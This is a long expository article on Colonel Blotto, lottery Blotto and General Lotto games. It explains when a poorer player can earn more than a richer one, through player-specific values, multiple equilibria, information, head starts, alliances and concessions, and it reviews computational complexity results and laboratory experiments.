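The proof adapts the argument about copying the opponent to the lottery game. A player can multiply each amount in the opponent's equilibrium allocation by the ratio of its own budget to the opponent's, which uses exactly its own budget. If the richer player has 12 units and the poorer player spends 6 and 3, the richer player can spend 8 and 4. It then wins each battlefield with probability 12/21, so it earns 12/21 of its total value, however it values the battlefields, and must earn at least as much at equilibrium.

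This argument also works for the poorer player, who can scale down the richer player's allocation. In the worked example, the guaranteed shares are 0.528 for the richer player and 0.472 for the poorer one, and each player earns more than their guaranteed share. Scaling down doesn't work in the Colonel Blotto game, because the poorer player would lose every battlefield where the richer player spends anything.

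The poorer player can therefore be ahead only if both players earn more than half of their own totals. It then leads because both players benefit from valuing the battlefields differently, and the poorer player benefits more.

### General results for two players

In *The lottery Blotto game*, Osório (2013) extended Friedman's solution to players who value the battlefields differently and computed all the equilibria in which neither player randomises, whatever those values are. Kim and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players and characterised all the equilibria for two players.

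These results don't give a simple formula for how much each player spends. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2019) describes Osório's solutions for values that differ between the players as numerical approximations. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* notes that nobody has found a closed form for these equilibria.

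The difficulty is in solving for c. With common values, c is the ratio of the budgets. With player-specific values, c solves an equation whose degree can be as high as 2n − 1, where n is the number of battlefields. This can mean a cubic equation for two battlefields and a fifth-degree equation for three, and fifth-degree equations have no general formula in terms of roots. A computer can still find c to any accuracy, and the spending and payoffs can then be calculated from it.

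The equation can also have more than one solution. Each positive solution gives an equilibrium, because each player's allocation is then a best reply to the other's. Kim and colleagues' method finds all of them, and their paper includes an example of a game with several equilibria.

When the higher allocation wins each battlefield, equilibria are harder to find. *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum colonel Blotto games* (2012) studies players with "differing relative intensities", meaning that they value the battlefields differently, and shows that some of these games have equilibria in which neither player randomises. Suppose two players have equal budgets, and one values two battlefields at 0.9 and 0.1 while the other values them at 0.1 and 0.9. If each puts its whole budget on its favourite, each earns 0.9, and neither can take the other battlefield without giving up its own.

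This equilibrium fails if one player has a slightly larger budget because, as in the game of 12 units against 9, the richer player can beat any division it knows on every battlefield. So under this rule, the poorer player can end up ahead only in an equilibrium with mixed strategies. According to Vu and colleagues, nobody had proved or disproved by 2019 that the Colonel Blotto game with player-specific values always has an equilibrium.

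## Can one game have equilibria that favour different players?

One game can have equilibria that favour different players if the players value the battlefields differently. In one General Lotto game, where players only have to stay within their budgets on average, two players with equal budgets have five equilibria. In one equilibrium, Red earns 0.93 of the total value it places on the battlefields and Blue earns 0.54 of its own total, and in another the payoffs are reversed. Even with a slightly smaller budget than Blue, Red can be far ahead in one equilibrium and far behind in another.

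The example with equal budgets comes from Kovenock and Roberson, whose paper the journal *Economic Theory* published in 2021.

### Every battlefield as an auction

A player who puts a unit on one battlefield can't use it on another. Kovenock and Roberson measure what the player gives up by how much the player's payoff would rise with one more unit of budget, which we can call the marginal value of the player's budget. If Red's marginal value is half a point per unit, a battlefield worth 9 points to Red is worth 18 units.

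Each player then acts as if every battlefield were a separate all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay their bids, whoever wins. Suppose a battlefield is worth 10 units to one bidder and 2 units to the other. The weaker bidder never bids more than 2, so the stronger bidder doesn't need to either. In equilibrium, the stronger bidder draws a bid uniformly between 0 and 2. The weaker bidder bids nothing 80 per cent of the time and otherwise draws from the same range. The stronger bidder spends 1 unit on average, the weaker spends 0.2, and the stronger wins 90 per cent of the time.

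If the battlefield were worth 8 units to the weaker bidder, the two would spend 4 and 3.2 units on average, and the stronger would win only 60 per cent of the time. In general, if the battlefield is worth S units to the stronger bidder and W to the weaker, they spend

W/2 and W²/(2S)

on average, and the weaker bidder wins with probability W/(2S).

Which player is the stronger bidder on a battlefield depends on the ratio of their prices. Let g be Red's price divided by Blue's. Red is the stronger bidder if the battlefield's value to Red, divided by its value to Blue, is more than g. When g is low, Red has budget to spare compared with Blue, so Red can be the stronger bidder even on battlefields that Blue values more.

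Kovenock and Roberson prove that any pair of prices that leads both players to spend exactly their budgets on average gives an equilibrium of the General Lotto game, and that every equilibrium arises in this way. To find all the equilibria, we therefore need every value of g that balances both budgets. With common values there is only one, and it gives the richer player 1 − b/2 and the poorer player b/2, where b is the poorer player's budget divided by the richer player's. There can be several when the players' relative values differ, as *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) also notes.

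### Five ways to balance the same budgets

In Kovenock and Roberson's example, the players have equal budgets and value a tenth of the battlefields alike. They value the rest in opposite ways. The smallest version has 20 battlefields. We can give each player 20 units and 100 points to win:

- Nine battlefields are worth 9 points each to Red and 1 point each to Blue. These are Red's favourites.
- Nine are worth 1 point each to Red and 9 points each to Blue. These are Blue's favourites.
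- Two are worth 5 points each to both players.

If g is between 1/9 and 1, Red is the stronger bidder on its own favourites and on the two shared battlefields, and Blue is the stronger bidder on Blue's favourites. Let p be Red's price and q be Blue's. Adding up the average spending on all 20 battlefields gives

(19/q + q/p²)/2 for Red and (11p/q² + 9/p)/2 for Blue.

The budgets are equal, so these must be equal too. Multiplying both by 2p and replacing p/q with g gives

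19g + 1/g = 11g² + 9.

The solutions of this equation are 1, (4 + √5)/11 ≈ 0.567 and (4 − √5)/11 ≈ 0.160. Because the players' positions are mirror images, the reciprocals of the last two, about 1.764 and 6.236, also balance the budgets. The table gives all five equilibria.

| Red's price divided by Blue's | Red's units on Blue's favourites | Blue's units on Red's favourites | Red's payoff | Blue's payoff |
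|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.160 | 13.4 | 0.06 | 0.9259 | 0.5383 |
| 0.567 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.8650 | 0.7618 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8200 | 0.8200 |
| 1.764 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.7618 | 0.8650 |
| 6.236 | 0.06 | 13.4 | 0.5383 | 0.9259 |

Each payoff is a share of the player's own total battlefield value. Dividing instead by the value of the player's most valuable battlefield would give the same ranking, because both players have the same list of values in a different order.

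### How an unequal equilibrium sustains itself

In the equilibrium that most favours Red, the players divide their budgets as follows.

| | Red's favourites | Shared battlefields | Blue's favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red's total spending | 3.1 | 3.5 | 13.4 |
| Blue's total spending | 0.06 | 0.55 | 19.4 |
| Red's chance of winning each | 99.1% | 92.0% | 34.6% |

Red spends two-thirds of its budget on battlefields that are worth only 9 per cent of the total to it. Blue needs almost its whole budget to defend them, so it has little left to attack the battlefields Red values most. Red can therefore defend those with about 3 units and use most of the rest to attack.

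Blue can't earn more by moving units to Red's favourites. Red never puts more than 0.69 units on any of them, but winning one is worth only 1 point to Blue, so Blue would earn at most 1.45 points per unit there. It already earns that much by defending its own favourites. Red earns only about 0.23 points from each extra unit, wherever it spends it, but it has no better use for its units.

In the mirror-image equilibrium, Blue attacks and Red defends. In the equal equilibrium, each player puts only one unit on the other's favourite battlefields and half its budget on the two shared ones.

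Kovenock and Roberson explain why more than one price ratio can balance the budgets. As g rises, Red's units become more valuable to it compared with Blue's. The contests in which Red is the stronger bidder become closer, and both players spend more on them. The contests in which Blue is the stronger bidder become more one-sided, and both players spend less on them. These changes can cancel out for both players at several different ratios.

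### What happens when one player has less

Kovenock and Roberson show that the four unequal equilibria survive small changes in the budgets and in every battlefield's value, even if the changes leave no two battlefields with the same ratio of values. At each of the four price ratios, the curve whose zeros are the solutions crosses zero instead of touching it, so a small change moves the crossing without removing it. Their argument doesn't cover the equal equilibrium, because at g = 1 neither player is the stronger bidder on the shared battlefields.

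They don't say what this means for a poorer player, but it follows that a player with a slightly smaller budget can be far ahead in one equilibrium and far behind in another. Their formulas give the size of the difference. If Red has 19 units and Blue still has 20, the equation becomes

19g + 1/g = 0.95 × (11g² + 9)

for g between 1/9 and 1, with a similar equation for g above 1. Three price ratios now balance the budgets.

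| Red's price divided by Blue's | Red's payoff, with 19 units | Blue's payoff, with 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.186 | 0.919 | 0.578 |
| 0.427 | 0.881 | 0.728 |
| 6.99 | 0.503 | 0.931 |

With common values, Red would earn 0.475 and Blue 0.525. Here, the gap can be about 0.34 in Red's favour or 0.43 in Blue's.

All five equilibria remain, with somewhat different payoffs, while Red has more than about 19.5 units. Between about 18 and 19.5 units, there are three. The two that favour Red become more alike as its budget falls, and both disappear at about 18.02 units. Just above that point, Red earns about 0.90 in them and Blue about 0.66. With exactly 18 units, only the equilibrium that favours Blue is left, and Red earns 0.47 and Blue 0.94.

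In every General Lotto equilibrium, the poorer player earns at least b/2 of its total value, because it can copy the richer player's strategy with probability b and spend nothing the rest of the time, which keeps it within its budget on average. Kovenock and Roberson use this argument in one of their proofs. With 19 units against 20, Red can always get at least 0.475, and its worst equilibrium is only slightly better.

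### Do these equilibria survive a strict budget?

Kovenock and Roberson give a condition under which a General Lotto equilibrium carries over to the Colonel Blotto game. They group battlefields that have the same pair of values. In a group of k battlefields, the weaker bidder's W must be at least 2/k of the stronger bidder's S. Each player can then give every group a fixed part of the budget, as in the method of Schwartz and colleagues for common values.

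In the equilibrium that most favours Red, each of Red's favourite battlefields is worth only 0.018 times as many units to Blue as to Red, so the condition requires at least 113 of these battlefields. They make up 45 per cent of the total, and each group must contain a whole number of battlefields, so the smallest game that meets the condition has 260. The equilibria with payoffs of 0.8650 and 0.7618 need at least 80 battlefields, and the one with equal payoffs needs at least 40.

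These numbers are much larger than necessary, because a player doesn't have to give each group a fixed amount and can offset a large draw on Blue's favourites with small draws elsewhere. Perchet and colleagues allow for this, and their exact condition for common values has the same form here. An equilibrium carries over with the same distribution on every battlefield if and only if no amount in it is more than the smaller budget.

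With 20 battlefields and 20 units per player, the largest amount is about 4.3 units in the two most unequal equilibria, 9.0 in the next two and 10 in the equal one. All five therefore carry over to the Colonel Blotto game. So do the three equilibria for 19 units against 20, where the largest amount is 7.8. Even with strict budgets, a poorer player can be far ahead in one equilibrium and far behind in another equilibrium of the same game.

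The condition can fail when there are very few battlefields. If each group is a single battlefield, Red's values are 81, 10 and 9 and Blue's are 9, 10 and 81. The General Lotto game has the same five pairs of payoffs as before, because splitting a battlefield into equal parts doesn't change them. But in the four unequal equilibria, the players would sometimes have to put more than 28 units on one battlefield, and they have only 20. Only the equal equilibrium carries over. If we split each player's favourite battlefield in two, making five battlefields, the most a player has to put on one battlefield is 20 units, and all five equilibria carry over.

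Kovenock and Roberson's list of equilibria is complete for General Lotto, but a Colonel Blotto game may have other equilibria in which the players use different distributions. Kovenock and Roberson's method doesn't give an equilibrium when none of the General Lotto equilibria fits the budgets.

### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

All the equilibria of a General Lotto game are easy to find. Perchet and colleagues sort the battlefields by the ratio of the two players' values. While the price ratio g lies between two neighbouring value ratios, the stronger bidder on each battlefield stays the same, and g can be found by solving a cubic equation. A game with n battlefields has at most n + 1 such intervals, with at most three solutions in each, so it has between 1 and 3n + 3 price ratios.

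Bichler and Ghosh use this search in their 2026 paper on computing Colonel Blotto equilibria. Their method checks whether any of the price ratios meets the exact condition for strict budgets. If one does, the method produces an exact equilibrium and a way to draw allocations from it, in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than the number of battlefields. If none does, the method gives no answer. Their algorithm for games outside this range needs common values.

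Finding an equilibrium becomes much harder with more players. In *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, Bichler and Ghosh (2026) prove that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard when players allocate whole units and tied players split a battlefield equally, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. This holds even if each player has only three units, although the proof requires the approximation to become more accurate as the number of players grows.

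Their proof builds a game that imitates a logic circuit. Each variable has its own player, who puts one unit on each of two battlefields and chooses where to put a third. That choice stands for 0 or 1. Other players, with one or two units, move between battlefields in response. Their moves give players further along the circuit a reason to choose the values its rules require. An accurate enough equilibrium therefore gives a solution to the circuit, which is already known to be PPAD-hard to find. An equilibrium is easy to find when every player has one unit, but the case of two units is open.

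The number of players in that proof grows with the circuit. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even with five players, again with whole units and split ties. But if every tied player receives the battlefield's full value, a fast algorithm can find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

The paper lists as an open problem whether there is a fast way to find an approximate equilibrium for every two-player game with whole units and player-specific values, when the higher allocation wins each battlefield.

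### Which equilibrium will the players choose?

Even with a fast way of finding equilibria, the players would still have to settle on one. Which one they choose doesn't matter in a constant-sum game. Dziubiński notes that equilibria of the whole-unit game with common values are interchangeable, so if the players choose strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

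In Kovenock and Roberson's example, both players can do worse if they use strategies from different equilibria. If each has 20 units and uses its strategy from the equilibrium that favours it most, each puts 13.4 units on the other's favourites and 3.1 on its own. Each wins its own favourites about 36 per cent of the time and earns about 0.40 of its total, which is less than either would earn in any of the five equilibria.

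If each player instead uses its strategy from the equilibrium that favours the other, both mostly defend their own favourites and earn about 0.86 each. That is more than the 0.82 they each get in the equal equilibrium, but it isn't stable, because either player could earn 0.9259 by switching to attacking.

The players also disagree about which equilibrium is best, because each step down the table of five is better for Blue and worse for Red. With equal budgets, the equilibrium with equal payoffs is a natural guess because the players' positions are mirror images. But when Red has 19 units, no equilibrium gives them nearly equal payoffs.

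Kovenock and Roberson find all the equilibria of the General Lotto game but give no rule for choosing among them. To predict whether Red will earn 0.92 or 0.50 of its total with 19 units against 20, we would need to know something besides the budgets and values, such as what each player expects the other to do.

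## Can information, position, costs or allies outweigh a larger budget?

Even when the players agree on what each battlefield is worth, the poorer player can earn more if it has better information, units already in place or more effective units. If unspent units keep their value, the richer player's lead can fall to zero but doesn't reverse. With three or more players, larger budgets still earn more in General Lotto, but a player who has to fight several opponents separately can earn less than each of them, even if they are all poorer.

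### Knowing which battlefield matters

Suppose one of three battlefields, chosen at random, is worth 10 points and the other two are worth 1 point each. The richer player has 12 units and the poorer player has 9, but only the poorer player knows which battlefield is worth 10 points.

The poorer player knows which battlefield is valuable and can put all 9 units there. The richer player doesn't know which one it is and can match 9 units on only one battlefield, so it wins the valuable one at most a third of the time. The poorer player therefore averages at least 6.67 of the 12 points, or 0.556 of the total.

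With only two battlefields, a player with even a slightly larger budget earns at least as much as the poorer player, but information can still help the poorer player a lot. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* gives the exact payoffs when each battlefield is equally likely to be the more valuable one.

Suppose the values are 8 and 2, and the budgets are again 12 and 9. With probability 0.8, the informed player puts 6 units on the valuable battlefield and 3 on the other. Otherwise, it puts all 9 on the valuable one. The richer player puts 1.5, 4.5, 7.5 or 10.5 units on the first battlefield, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The informed player earns 0.48 of the total, compared with 0.375 if neither player knew the values. If it had 7 units instead of 9, information would raise its share from 0.25 to 0.4.

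The paper also solves a General Lotto game with three battlefields, each equally likely to be the valuable one. Suppose the valuable battlefield is worth 4 points, the others 1 point each, and the budgets are still 12 and 9. On average, the richer player puts 4 units on each battlefield, while the informed player puts about 7.3 on the valuable one and 0.9 on each of the others. The informed player wins the valuable battlefield 78 per cent of the time and each of the others 17 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.576 of the total value.

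The informed player's advantage depends on how much of the value is in one battlefield. With 9 units against 12, it earns more than half if each smaller battlefield is worth less than about 43 per cent of the valuable one. With 6 units, that threshold falls to 2/11, or about 18 per cent. With 4 units or fewer, the informed player can't earn more than half, because the uninformed player averages 4 units on every battlefield.

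By the same comparison, if the two players have equal budgets and the smaller battlefields are worth almost nothing, one player could give up two-thirds of its budget to learn the battlefields' values and still break even.

### Units already in place

A player may start the contest with an advantage on some battlefields. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (Vu and Loiseau, 2021) adds two factors to the rule for winning a battlefield. A head start counts towards a player's total there without using any of its budget, and the effectiveness of a unit may differ between players and between battlefields.

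Consider a General Lotto game with five equal battlefields. The richer player has 10 units and the poorer player has 8, but the poorer player also has 1 unit in place on every battlefield. Vu and Loiseau's formulas give the following equilibrium:

- The richer player leaves each battlefield empty a third of the time and otherwise puts between 1 and 5 units there, with all amounts equally likely.
- The poorer player adds nothing to its head start a fifth of the time and otherwise adds between 0 and 4 units, again with all amounts equally likely.

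The richer player leaves each battlefield empty with probability 1/3, and the poorer player then wins it. When the richer player competes, the poorer player wins 40 per cent of the time. The poorer player therefore wins each battlefield with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, compared with 0.4 without the head start.

Copying the poorer player's allocation fails here because an exact copy always loses by 1 unit. Despite having the smaller budget, the poorer player has 13 units in total, against the richer player's 10.

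Units already in place are worth slightly less than units the player can move, because the opponent knows where they are and can avoid wasting small amounts against them. A player with 13 movable units against 10 would earn 0.615, compared with 0.6 here. The poorer player, whose budget is 2 units short, needs about 2.1 units in place, spread evenly, to draw level.

A head start helps a player when it is added to the budget, but a player usually earns less if it has to take the head start out of its own budget. Vu and Loiseau computed a case in which both players have 10 units and one commits part of its budget in advance. The more that player commits, the less it earns. When it commits a large part, it does better to concentrate those units on the most valuable battlefield than to spread them evenly. According to *When showing your hand pays off* (2020), the weaker of two players never gains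 by committing resources in advance.

When a player's units are equally effective on every battlefield, that effectiveness acts as a multiplier on the player's budget. For example, if the poorer player's 9 units count as 13.5 against the richer player's 12, the poorer player earns 0.556 of the total in General Lotto.

Adding to a head start can stop being useful when effectiveness varies between battlefields. Vu and Loiseau considered four equal battlefields where one player's units are five or ten times as effective as the opponent's on two and correspondingly weaker on the other two. Once that player has a head start of 2 units on every battlefield, adding more hardly raises its payoff, because it already wins the two battlefields where its units are strong, and its units are too weak to gain much on the others.

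### When unspent units keep their value

In the game that Roberson and Kvasov study, a player's payoff is the value of the battlefields it wins minus the units it spends. This could describe firms in a research race, where a firm keeps any money it doesn't spend.

Copying the poorer player no longer limits what that player earns, because the two payoffs don't add up to a fixed total.

In equilibrium, if the battlefields are valuable enough, both players spend everything and win the same shares as in the ordinary game. If the battlefields are worth less, the richer player holds some units back. If they are worth so little that each player's budget is at least half their total value, each player spends half the total value on average, and neither makes a net gain. The table shows all three cases for 12 units against 9 on three equal battlefields.

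| Value of each battlefield | Richer player's spending | Poorer player's spending | Richer player's net payoff | Poorer player's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 10.4 | 9 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, each player wins 9 points on average and spends 9 units. The richer player could spend 3 more units, but it would win only 3 more points on average, so it would gain nothing.

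In all the equilibria Roberson and Kvasov describe, the richer player's net payoff is at least as large as the poorer player's. When the budgets are far apart, some games also have equilibria with different payoffs, which their formulas don't cover.

### Three or more players

With a third player, the argument that the richest player can copy the second richest player's strategy no longer proves that the richest earns the most, because copying may lower the second richest player's payoff.

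Duffy and Matros showed that players with larger budgets earn more in the lottery game with any number of players. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multiplayer General Lotto Blotto game* that the General Lotto game has an equilibrium for any number of players and any budgets and battlefield values. They do not rank the players' payoffs, but two of their results are enough to do so when all players share the same battlefield values.

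At equilibrium, each player earns a fixed return per unit, which is the same on every battlefield. On some battlefields, a player may also earn a bonus from the chance that every opponent has left the battlefield empty. At most one player earns a bonus on any given battlefield.

Allocating slightly more than the largest amount anyone ever puts on a battlefield wins it for certain. A player without a bonus there must therefore already earn, per unit, at least the battlefield's value divided by that largest amount, or it would move units there. Players who compete there without a bonus earn exactly that much per unit.

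This return must be the same on every battlefield, and only one player can have bonuses on any of them. Everyone else earns in proportion to their budget, while the player with bonuses earns more than that. This player must also spend, on average, at least as much on each battlefield as any other player, and so has the largest budget.

In the General Lotto game with common values, players with larger budgets therefore earn more, however many players there are. With 12, 9 and 4 units, there is an equilibrium in which they earn 0.533, 0.323 and 0.144 of the total. In the lottery game, they would earn 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. If two players tie for the largest budget, neither has a bonus, and everyone earns in proportion to their budget. Players with 12, 12 and 9 units then earn 0.364, 0.364 and 0.273.

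This argument lets players exceed their budgets on some draws, so it doesn't settle the Colonel Blotto game with three or more players. It also requires common values. Without them, a poorer player can earn more even in a two-player game.

### Two fronts

The players in these games all compete for the same battlefields. The situation is different when one player has to fight two others on separate sets of battlefields.

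Suppose a player with 12 units faces two opponents with 9 units each, on separate sets of battlefields worth the same total value. In General Lotto, this player can win at most a third of the combined value. If it divides its budget evenly, each opponent wins two-thirds of the value of its set. The player with 12 units is the richest of the three, but its opponents have 18 units between them, and it can't use the same unit against both.

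### Gaining by giving units away

With two players and common values, a player can't gain by having a smaller budget, but it can when two players face a common adversary. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) reports that Kovenock and Roberson showed in 2012 that when one player gives part of its budget to another, both can end up with higher payoffs.

In Hakobyan and colleagues' main example, with the budgets multiplied by ten, Red has 4 units and fights the adversary over battlefields worth 12 points. Blue has 12 units and fights the same adversary over other battlefields worth 10 points. The adversary has 10 units, sees both budgets, and then decides how many units to send against each player. Blue can give units to Red before the adversary decides. The table shows what happens if Blue gives Red 2 units.

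| | Without a gift | After Blue gives Red 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Red's budget | 4 | 6 |
| Blue's budget | 12 | 10 |
| Adversary's units against Red | 7.59 | 8.49 |
| Adversary's units against Blue | 2.41 | 1.51 |
| Red's payoff, out of 12 | 3.16 | 4.24 |
| Blue's payoff, out of 10 | 9.00 | 9.24 |
| Adversary's payoff, out of 22 | 9.84 | 8.51 |

Blue earns more with 10 units than it did with 12, because the adversary moves almost a full unit away from Blue to fight Red. Before the gift, an extra unit earned the adversary about 0.42 points against either player. If the adversary divided its units the same way after the gift, an extra unit would earn it 0.5 points against Blue but 0.625 against Red. Red is now closer to the adversary in strength on its battlefields, so the adversary gains more by adding units there.

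A gift only helps both players under certain conditions. It has to come from the player with more units per point of value, which is Blue in this example. If the adversary outspends Red but not Blue, and sends units against both, a gift that helps them both exists exactly when

(Red's budget + Blue's budget) / adversary's budget > 2 × √(Blue's value × Red's budget / (Red's value × Blue's budget)).

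In the example, the left side is 1.6 and the right side is about 1.05.

Both players can gain from the gift even if some of it is lost on the way. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) gives the share that must arrive for this to happen. In the example, about 55 per cent must arrive. If Blue destroyed the 2 units instead, its payoff would fall from 9.00 to 8.46. The adversary would then send more units against Blue, because Blue would be weaker and Red no stronger.

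Red and Blue may also have to decide on a gift without knowing the adversary's exact budget. Hakobyan and colleagues ask when a gift helps both players for every adversary budget within a given margin of the players' estimate. In the example, such a gift exists if the margin is less than about 24 per cent. With a larger margin, the adversary might have fewer than 7.59 units and would then send them all against Red, so Blue would win all its battlefields without giving anything away.

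### Giving up a battlefield

A player can also divert a common adversary by giving up value. Paarporn and Marden list such concessions among the strategies that become important with more than two players.

In the earlier example, an adversary with 12 units faces two opponents, Red and Blue, who have 9 units each. If Red's battlefields are worth 100 points and Blue's are worth 102, the adversary sends about 9.1 units against Blue and only 2.9 against Red, because Blue's battlefields are worth slightly more. Blue then earns 50.5 points and Red earns 83.8.

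Now suppose Blue publicly gives up a battlefield worth 3 points. Its remaining battlefields are worth 99 points, slightly less than Red's, so the adversary sends about 9.0 units against Red and 3.0 against Blue. Blue's payoff rises to 82.7 points, and Red's falls to 49.7. Blue gave up 3 points and gained 32, but almost all of the gain came at Red's expense, whereas the gift of units helped both players.

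Red could respond by giving up one of its own battlefields. *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2023) considers a more cooperative arrangement, in which one player can give the other both units and battlefields before their adversary divides its budget, as long as both players gain.

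## What happens when people play with unequal budgets?

In laboratory experiments where both players value the battlefields alike, the richer player earns more, usually by about as much as theory predicts. Most poorer players work out that they have to give up some battlefields to win others. No published experiment seems to combine unequal budgets with player-specific values, so nobody knows whether the poorer player would ever earn more in practice, as theory allows in that case.

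### The poorer side's share

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) had 128 students at Purdue University divide tokens over eight boxes of equal value. In each pair, one player had 200 tokens and the other had 120. Everyone played 15 rounds in which the player who put more tokens in a box won it, and 15 rounds under the lottery rule. Half the students met a randomly chosen opponent each round, and the other half kept the same opponent throughout.

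*Age-related differences in strategic competition* (Horn, Avrahami and colleagues, 2021) compared 120 adults aged 19 to 35 with 120 aged 65 to 81. Two-thirds of them played with unequal budgets, with one player dividing 48 points over four fields and the other dividing 96. Each person had the smaller budget for 25 rounds and the larger one for another 25. After each round, the computer drew one field at random, with equal probability, and the player with more points there won 20 euro cents. A player's chance of winning a round was therefore their expected share of the four fields.

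Casella, Laslier and Macé (2017), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, used teams instead of single players. They were studying a voting rule that gives each voter several votes to spread as they like, so that a permanent minority can win some issues. Each of the 135 students at Columbia University had four balls to put into four urns, so the smaller team had the smaller budget. The team with more balls in an urn won it. The students played ten rounds without talking, then ten in which team members could send each other messages.

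The table compares the poorer side's share of the total value with the equilibrium prediction.

| Experiment | Budgets | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, higher amount wins | 120 against 200 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, lottery rule | 120 against 200 | 0.375 | 0.36 |
| Horn and colleagues, average of all groups | 48 against 96 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
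| Casella and colleagues, two against four, no messages | 8 against 16 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Casella and colleagues, two against three, no messages | 8 against 12 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Casella and colleagues, two against three, with messages | 8 against 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The richer players earned slightly more than predicted under both of Chowdhury and colleagues' rules, but neither difference was statistically significant. In Horn and colleagues' study, poorer players won 27 per cent of rounds when both players were young, and 22 per cent when an older player faced a younger, richer one. When both had 48 points, younger players won 56 per cent of rounds against older ones. A larger budget mattered much more than age, though. Older players with 96 points won 74 per cent of rounds against younger players with 48.

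The largest gap in the table is for the games in which teams of two played teams of three and couldn't send messages. In the equilibrium that Casella and colleagues use as their benchmark, each member of the larger team puts one ball in every urn, so each urn gets three. Each member of the smaller team picks two urns at random and puts two balls in each. The smaller team wins an urn only if both members picked it, which happens a quarter of the time.

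In the laboratory, many members of the larger team put their balls in only two or three urns, leaving few in the others. That probably helped the smaller team win a third of the urns, although this difference wasn't statistically significant either. A single player with 8 balls against 12 would also win a third, so the smaller team lost nothing by being unable to coordinate.

### Did the poorer players concentrate their budgets?

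When one player has 120 tokens and the other has 200, theory predicts that the poorer player leaves each box empty 40 per cent of the time and otherwise puts up to 50 tokens in it. Chowdhury and colleagues found that poorer players did often leave boxes empty, while richer players usually put something in all of them. Only 0.5 per cent of all amounts were above 50 tokens. Both chose very small and fairly large amounts more often than predicted.

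The members of smaller teams in the urn experiment concentrated their balls even more consistently. Without messages, only 7 of 48 ever put balls in more than two of the four urns. Members of larger teams had more trouble deciding what to do. Some covered every urn, while others behaved like members of the smaller team. In the games of four against two, members of the larger team put all four balls in one urn 12 per cent of the time.

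People adjusted to their opponent's budget as well as their own. In Horn and colleagues' study, players with 48 points left more fields empty against an opponent with 96 points than against one with 48. Younger players adjusted more than older ones.

Avrahami and Kareev (2009), in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, had already found that both weak and strong players take their relative strength into account. Their 144 participants played a game in which the experimenters opened one random box for each player and compared the amounts. One player's first box might be compared with the other's third, so it didn't matter which box held which amount. The expected payoff is the same as in a Colonel Blotto game with equal battlefields where both players shuffle their amounts before placing them. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, payoffs in this experiment also matched the theory.

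Players found it harder to be unpredictable. When Chowdhury and colleagues' students changed opponents every round, richer players put the same amount in a box as in the previous round 52 per cent of the time, and poorer players 36 per cent of the time. Players were also more likely to put a large amount in a box if they had just won it. A new opponent couldn't see these habits, so they did little harm. With the same opponent throughout, the repetition rates fell to about 18 per cent for richer players and 24 per cent for poorer players, and players who varied their amounts more from round to round earned more. The richer player's share was almost the same in both cases, at 0.70 with changing opponents and 0.71 with a fixed one.

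### Why mistakes cost so little

Close payoffs don't show that people played the equilibrium strategies, because when the higher amount wins, many strategies earn the same against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. Suppose the richer player spreads 200 tokens as theory recommends, with each box equally likely to get any amount from 0 to 50. A poorer player who puts 15 tokens in every box then wins 30 per cent of the boxes on average, which is the equilibrium share. So does one who puts 40 tokens in each of three boxes. Against a poorer player who follows the equilibrium strategy, the richer player wins 70 per cent of the boxes on average with any division that puts some tokens, but no more than 50, in every box.

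Concentrating tokens on fewer boxes helps the poorer player when the richer player is less careful. If the richer player puts 25 tokens in each of eight boxes, the poorer player wins none by putting 15 in each, but wins four by putting 30 in each of four. In Horn and colleagues' game, the poorer player won 25 per cent of rounds, compared with the roughly 1 per cent expected if both players had assigned each point to one of the four fields at random.

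Casella and colleagues show that a minority can win some issues with only a rough version of a good strategy. In one of their calculations, ten majority voters face six minority voters, and each voter has four votes to spread over four issues. If every minority voter puts all four votes on one randomly chosen issue, the minority wins about 21 per cent of the issues against a majority that votes at random, and about 14 per cent against a majority that knows this rule and replies as well as possible.

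Under the lottery rule, by contrast, uneven spending lowers a player's expected earnings. In the only equilibrium, both players divide their budgets equally across the boxes. Yet in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, richer players put exactly their equal share of 25 tokens in a box only 43 to 45 per cent of the time, and poorer players put exactly their equal share of 15 in a box 34 to 37 per cent of the time.

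The poorer players' amounts varied more, with a standard deviation of about 9 tokens around an average of 15, compared with about 7.5 around 25 for the richer players. Because extra tokens in a box bring diminishing returns, the greater variation hurts the poorer players. By a rough calculation from these figures, the difference in variation raises the richer player's share by about 0.02, enough to account for the gap between the predicted 0.625 and the observed 0.64.

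### When some battlefields are worth more

In *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and colleagues, 2021), 192 students played a lottery game with budgets of 200 and 160 tokens. There were four boxes worth a total of 60 points, and each pair played under one of three conditions. When the boxes were identical, richer players put 24.8 per cent of their budget in the box the researchers tracked, close to the predicted 25. When that box had a black circle on it instead of a white one, they put in 26.1 per cent, although the colour had no effect on payoffs. When it was worth 16.5 points and the others 14.5, they put in 33 per cent instead of the predicted 27.5. Poorer players made similar mistakes.

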